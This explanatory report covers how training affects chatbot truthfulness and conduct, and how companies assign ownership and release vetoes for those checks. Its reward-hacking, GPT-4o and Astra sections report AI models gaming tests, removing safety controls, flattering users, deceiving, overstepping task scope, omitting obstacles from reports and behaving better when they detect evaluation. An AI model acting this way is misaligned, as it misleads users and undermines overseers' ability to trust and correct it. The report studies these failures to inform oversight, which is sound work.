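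Training on correct answers can also repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of correct health advice. Afterwards, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code, so the health advice reduced the wider misbehaviour more than it reduced the insecure coding.

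Training on truthful data improved conduct in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas steering towards truth made it worse in Mahmoud and colleagues' tests. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different kinds of conduct. Mahmoud and colleagues counted how often the model complied with harmful requests, while Wang and colleagues mostly counted harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues found that these two behaviours can change separately. Their models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned. A company that tests only whether its chatbot refuses harmful requests could therefore miss dangerous advice given in answer to harmless questions.

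### Rewarding a model for gaming its tests

A correctness check can cause misbehaviour if a company rewards a model for passing it and the model learns to pass without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It remains a problem in coding, where a program usually tests the model's work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead downloaded the published fix.

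*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) presents puzzles with separate scores for passing the tests and for correct mathematics. If just 1% of the examples in a model's early training showed cheating, the model could learn to cheat. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

Anthropic found that the damage can extend to a model's behaviour. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarise, models that learned to game coding tests during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other situations. Further safety training on ordinary chats removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

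A method called *inoculation prompting* reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. During training, the developer tells the model that gaming the tests is acceptable, then leaves this instruction out when the model goes into use. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to associate cheating with disobedience and other bad behaviour. Anthropic began using the method to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction used in training can later trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that allowed wrong answers. When they repeated that exact instruction after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning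 in the training data also reduced misalignment. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they don't contradict Anthropic's result, but a company that trains a model with such an instruction should test it with similar ones.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects in a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. They compared it with a copy trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, which almost never tried to cheat. The cheating model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it was more likely than the honest copy to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety controls that got in the way of a goal.

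A stricter grader works because it makes cheating less profitable. Suppose a passing answer earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and a detected cheat earns −*k*. If the model can solve a task honestly with probability *p*, and the grader detects cheating with probability *d*, cheating has the higher average reward when

*d* < (1 − *p*) / (1 + *k*)

With no penalty and a 40% chance of honest success, the grader has to catch more than 60% of cheats to make cheating the worse option. If the model can't solve the task, cheating is the better option whenever it has any chance of going undetected, unless there is a penalty. In that case, a penalty of 4 means that catching just over 20% of cheats is enough. A grader used for training should therefore penalise cheating more heavily than failure, which requires it to tell them apart.

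### Training for warmth

Conduct rules can also cover a chatbot's manner, and changing its manner can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-70b, to sound warmer. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then tested the original and warm models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

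The warm models made more errors on all four, with an average increase of 7.4 percentage points. Their disadvantage was larger when the user seemed sad or stated a false belief:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
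| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so someone reading only the summary would expect a larger typical effect.

Suppose a voter writes, "I've had an awful week, but I think I still have until Friday to register." If the deadline has passed, a warm model is more likely to agree with the voter.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Shorter answers explain little of the difference either. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

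The usual tests would probably miss the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An owner who changes a chatbot's tone should therefore test it on messages from upset or mistaken users.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind, and that models learn this pattern from human text. If so, training on examples of kind but honest disagreement might prevent the errors, although the study didn't test that. The five models are now old, and large developers train their products more elaborately. But OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update shows that such problems can reach the public.

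### Safety rules and false statements

The evidence on training against harm is less clear than the evidence on training for warmth. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. On average, the models became 31% better at a test of recognising immoral acts and 25% less accurate on TruthfulQA. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate preferred answers. The data rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so safety training may not have caused the loss. The largest model had only about 7 billion parameters, and newer systems may not behave the same way.

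Training a model to avoid a subject can lead more directly to false statements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models from Chinese developers that censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. On 90 questions, the two main models tested sometimes refused, sometimes made false claims and occasionally gave the right answer. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B often answered wrongly, so the results don't show how common false answers are in general.

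The right answers suggest that the models had learned the facts and were then trained to suppress them. Contradictory sources in the training data could also produce mixed answers. But when Casademunt and colleagues asked them to judge their own replies, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the false answers.

A false statement is worse for a user than an open refusal. A voter, for example, may act on a false answer instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal. The company's figures could suggest the opposite, because the false statement would count as a successful answer in a tally of refusals and might pass a conduct check. A company that restricts a subject should run its correctness check on answers about that subject, using evidence from outside the model. It should also test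 whether the reasons the chatbot gives for refusing are true.

GPT-5.4 often detected risky prompts that it had answered unsafely, and these models similarly detected their own false answers. A separate judging call can therefore help catch false answers as well as unsafe ones, even if a company has only one model. This check is not enough on its own, because a model can't detect an error about something it never learned.

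### What shared internals mean for outside checks

Training a model to meet one standard may affect how well it meets the other, but some separation is possible. When Wang and colleagues strengthened a feature in GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters, the model recommended more illegal acts without making more factual errors. Strengthening a different feature, related to sarcasm, could make it state more falsehoods. Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy preserved refusals without lowering accuracy on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's safe-completion training improved helpfulness without reducing safety, though that comparison didn't measure truth.

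The connection between truth and conduct is inside the model that writes the answers, so it is not in itself a reason for a company to merge its outside checks. A separate verifier and a separate guard model have their own weights, and they judge the finished text. If retraining makes the answering model less safe, the guard model can still recognise a harmful answer as well as it did before.

The guard model will still let more harmful answers through, because the answering model produces more of them. Suppose the answering model receives 10,000 harmful requests and its rate of unsafe answers rises from 0.8% to 2.2%, as in the mild steering experiment. It would produce 220 unsafe answers instead of 80. A guard model that misses 31% of them, the rate for Llama Guard 4 on Meta's English test, would let about 68 through instead of 25, so the conduct team would see nearly three times as many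 misses without having changed anything.

Shared internals could be a reason to keep the checks separate. If a company fine-tunes one model to judge both truth and harm, later training to catch more factual errors might also change its verdicts on harm. None of these experiments trained a judge this way, so the size of the risk is unknown. Testing the judge on the same fixed sets of answers used to detect shifts after a model update would also reveal this change.

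The company should also test the answering model against both standards after any training, even if the training was meant to improve only one. The conduct tests need to include harmful requests, harmless questions to which the model might give unprompted bad advice, tasks with tools, and prompts in the same format as the new training data. The accuracy tests need to include questions on restricted subjects and messages from users who are upset or mistaken.

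Small test sets will miss some of these changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 0.8% to 2.2%, a company needs about 1,200 harmful requests per version of the model, if it tests each version on different requests. Detecting a 7.4-point rise in factual errors takes only about 500 questions per version if the original error rate is 20%.

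## Who owns each check and who can stop a release

Testing a retrained model against both standards protects users only if someone has the authority to act on a bad result. A company can give that authority to two owners, one for truth and one for harm, or to a single owner for both. "Separate" here means that different teams are responsible for the two checks, whether or not the checks use the same model.

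### The decisions an owner makes

An owner approves the policy text, chooses the source of truth, sets the threshold, picks the action that follows a flag, hears appeals and decides whether to block a release. For the Michigan voter who gets a registration deadline one week too late, a company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Whether every answer about when, where or how to vote needs a check against official sources | Conduct |
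| Source of truth | Which state page or database supplies the date, and how often someone updates it | Correctness |
| Threshold | How readily a classifier recognises a voting question | Both |
| Threshold | How much support a date needs before the voter sees it | Correctness |
| Action | Whether to replace the date or send the voter to the election office | Correctness, unless the user wants to mislead voters |
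| Appeal | What to do when a voter or county clerk reports a wrong date | Correctness, within hours near an election |
| Release veto | Whether to ship a new model version that gets more deadlines wrong | Either owner alone |

The owners have to agree on the first threshold because it affects the correctness team's workload. If the conduct team lowers it, more ordinary questions go to the correctness check.

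The source of truth has to include more than one registration deadline. A Michigan voter who misses the online deadline can still register in person with proof of residence, so if the record has only the online deadline, the chatbot would tell people it is too late to register when they still can.

The veto is the hardest power to assign because the company loses a launch when someone uses it. A senior executive may need the power to overrule a check's owner, but should have to give a written reason. OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows what can happen when people with doubts can't stop a release.

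### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. OpenAI's offline tests, which cover skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, generally looked fine, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release.

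No launch test measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Other staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague objection from its own experts against positive numbers. It launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

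User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and such a test is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please people too much.

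OpenAI spent two days monitoring the new version. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In this process, a formal check could block a release for harm, but not for general behaviour. The rule against flattery was written into policy but had no threshold, and the experts who sensed a problem could only advise. A blocking check for hallucination and deception alone might not have helped, because the update's main fault was flattery, which nobody was measuring. The company also needed a way to stop a launch based on human judgment.

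OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, even when A/B test results look good. Because hallucination is a failure of correctness, the first promise made truth a formal part of the release decision, alongside harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

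By 2026 OpenAI was using checks that could stop internal work with a model well before release. In August it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its rules, OpenAI then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of such models.

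A developer can stop training as well as a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it took. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet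 the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Neither fault falls under an ordinary correctness or conduct check, so the model's answers might have passed both. A company where only the owners of those two checks can stop a release could have released the model.

The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that OpenAI's process had changed since GPT-4o. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and this time the company acted on them before launch. But the researchers in 2026 had test results, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. This case therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep the harder half of its promise, to block a launch on an impression alone.

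OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although it too had become worse at one kind of reporting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

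The different outcomes are reasonable if the faults differed in severity. GPT-6.1 Astra was both more likely to exceed its instructions and less likely to report doing so. GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on improper actions, and OpenAI could substantially reduce the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent. But two outcomes don't reveal where the threshold lies, which an outside auditor would need to know to predict the next decision.

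The Codex instructions also don't come with the model, so a company that builds its own election chatbot on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work for tables of deadlines.

The owner of a check needs the power to withdraw a model after launch as well as to stop its release. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the owner may approve it on test scores that overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

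Some critics want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a release. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An outside veto would help most where a company profits from ignoring a risk. It would still depend on someone inside the company to run the tests and report bad results, so it would supplement the internal owners' work.

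### Safeguards that stay with the product

An owner also has to know where a safeguard operates. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search products with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner reports that in the October sample, Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions.

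According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner on Claude.ai, the company's own app, that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service. The app also adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation. As with Anthropic's 2024 pop-up, people who use the model through another company's software may not get the banner or the instructions.

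But the testers' reply is strong. If the error rate on the web is similar, the missing safeguards can't explain much of it. A banner that links to the right date also leaves the wrong date in the answer. The parties could settle the dispute by asking both interfaces the same questions on the same day, with web search on and off, and publishing the results separately.

Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would use voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Some of the October answers may predate that change. The change addresses the problem more directly than a banner does, because it gives the model a maintained source of voting information.

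Companies have raised the same objection before. Angwin and colleagues also used developer interfaces in a 2024 test, and Meta called the results "meaningless". PBS reported that four of the five chatbots in that test wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. The objection has some force for voters who use the company's own app, but none for those who use a chatbot that another business built on the same interface.

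OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) likewise says its Democracy Works data goes directly into ChatGPT. A county that builds a voter-help chatbot on an OpenAI or Anthropic model should therefore assume the chatbot has no election data unless the county supplies it, and should appoint someone to maintain the data.

### Who is responsible for voting answers

Anthropic and OpenAI both name the teams that deal with people who misuse their products in elections. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI lists its Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security, and Integrity teams. Neither company's election post names a team responsible for whether its models give the correct registration deadline.

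The published tests have the same gap. In April, Anthropic used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests to check whether Claude followed its usage policy, and two models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. It also tested whether they searched the web when asked about the midterms, and they did so 92% and 95% of the time. But a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the post gives no score for the accuracy of voting facts. Six months later, Gardner's testers found errors in a third of Claude's voting answers. The models may have changed in between, but both results could be true of the same model, because a chatbot can refuse every request for election misinformation and still give voters the wrong date.

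Traffic figures suggest that honest voters deserve at least as much attention as abusers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, while about 0.002% included requests that broke the election rules, at most five or so conversations in the sample. If only a tenth of the election conversations were about voting logistics, and 5.9% of those could mislead a voter (the average for all the products in Gardner's test), misleading answers would appear in about 0.003% of conversations, more often than the forbidden requests.

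The work is also concentrated on a single day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. The owner of a correctness check for voting answers has to plan computing power and staff for that day, when a mistake is also hardest to correct.

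Developers are more specific about who decides on catastrophic risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A wrong deadline in a model's output is far less harmful, so someone elsewhere in the company needs to own the check for such errors.

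### One owner or two

The simplest reason to have separate owners for the truth and harm checks is that few people have the expertise to do both well. A specialist in election law will notice when a chatbot confuses five calendar days with five business days, while an investigator of influence campaigns will notice when fifty accounts ask for the same false rumour.

Separate owners also make it harder to trade one goal for another unnoticed. A single owner under pressure to reduce refusals could loosen both checks and report that users are happier. If two owners each publish a miss rate, someone has to agree to the loss. Something like this happened during GPT-4o's training, when a signal for user approval gained influence at the expense of the signal that discouraged flattery, apparently without anyone deciding to accept more flattery.

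The argument against separate owners is that neither team may take responsibility for some errors. If each team assumes that the other checks voting dates, both can meet their targets while nobody is responsible for answers that are harmful because they are false. One team's changes can also raise the other's error rate. For example, training a model to be warmer can make it produce more factual errors.

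Separate teams duplicate work too, because both need election questions, labelled answers and people to review flagged conversations. Two vetoes also block more acceptable releases than one. If each owner wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 10%.

Meta's handling of Facebook posts is a useful precedent. From 2016, Meta paid outside fact-checking organisations to rate posts as true or false, then labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. Meta enforced its conduct rules itself and removed posts that broke them. Publishers who disputed a rating appealed to the fact-checker.

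Meta's conduct rules explicitly covered the overlap that matters for the Michigan voter. They banned posts that misrepresented the dates or methods of voting, so Meta could remove them without waiting for a fact-checker's rating. Meta also deliberately left a gap by generally exempting politicians' posts from fact-checking.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. The fact-checkers made their own judgments, but Meta controlled their funding and what happened after a rating, so it could remove the whole correctness check with one decision. An outside owner needs a contract that protects its role, or at least a company executive who has to answer publicly for removing it. The comparison with chatbot companies is limited because Meta's programme covered what users wrote, while a chatbot company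 is responsible for text that its own model produces.

The gaps are a serious drawback of separate ownership, but a company can close most of them with little effort. It can keep two owners and make one person responsible for each subject on which a false answer does real damage, such as voting, drug doses or accusations against living people. For voting, that person should probably come from the correctness team, which maintains the dates. Merging the two teams would close the same gaps but remove the protection against unnoticed trade-offs.

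### What official documents require

The *Generative AI Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists twelve risks. It lists "confabulation", its term for confidently stated false content, separately from dangerous, violent or hateful content. The profile suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system. NIST's broader risk framework calls for clear, documented responsibilities and for assessments that involve people who didn't build the system. Both documents are voluntary, and a company could follow them with one owner for both checks or a separate owner for each.

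The EU AI Act is binding, but its accuracy rule covers only high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and requires their instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. Article 17 requires their providers to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, which comes closer to requiring a named owner. High-risk systems include those meant to influence how people vote. A chatbot that only tells European voters how to register would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would make anyone responsible if it gave a wrong date.

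US bank regulators have defined independence more exactly. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, for example to estimate loan losses. They said that the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who develop or use it, should have no stake in whether it passes, and need enough authority for others to act on their findings.

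Under the guidance, the people who check a model are separate from those who build it. A chatbot company can do this and also give the truth and harm checks different owners, but separating builders from checkers matters even if one team runs both checks. In the GPT-4o case, though, authority mattered more than independence. OpenAI describes its expert testers as experienced model designers, so by a bank's standard they may have been too close to the product. They still noticed that something was wrong, but the update shipped because nobody had to act on their concerns.
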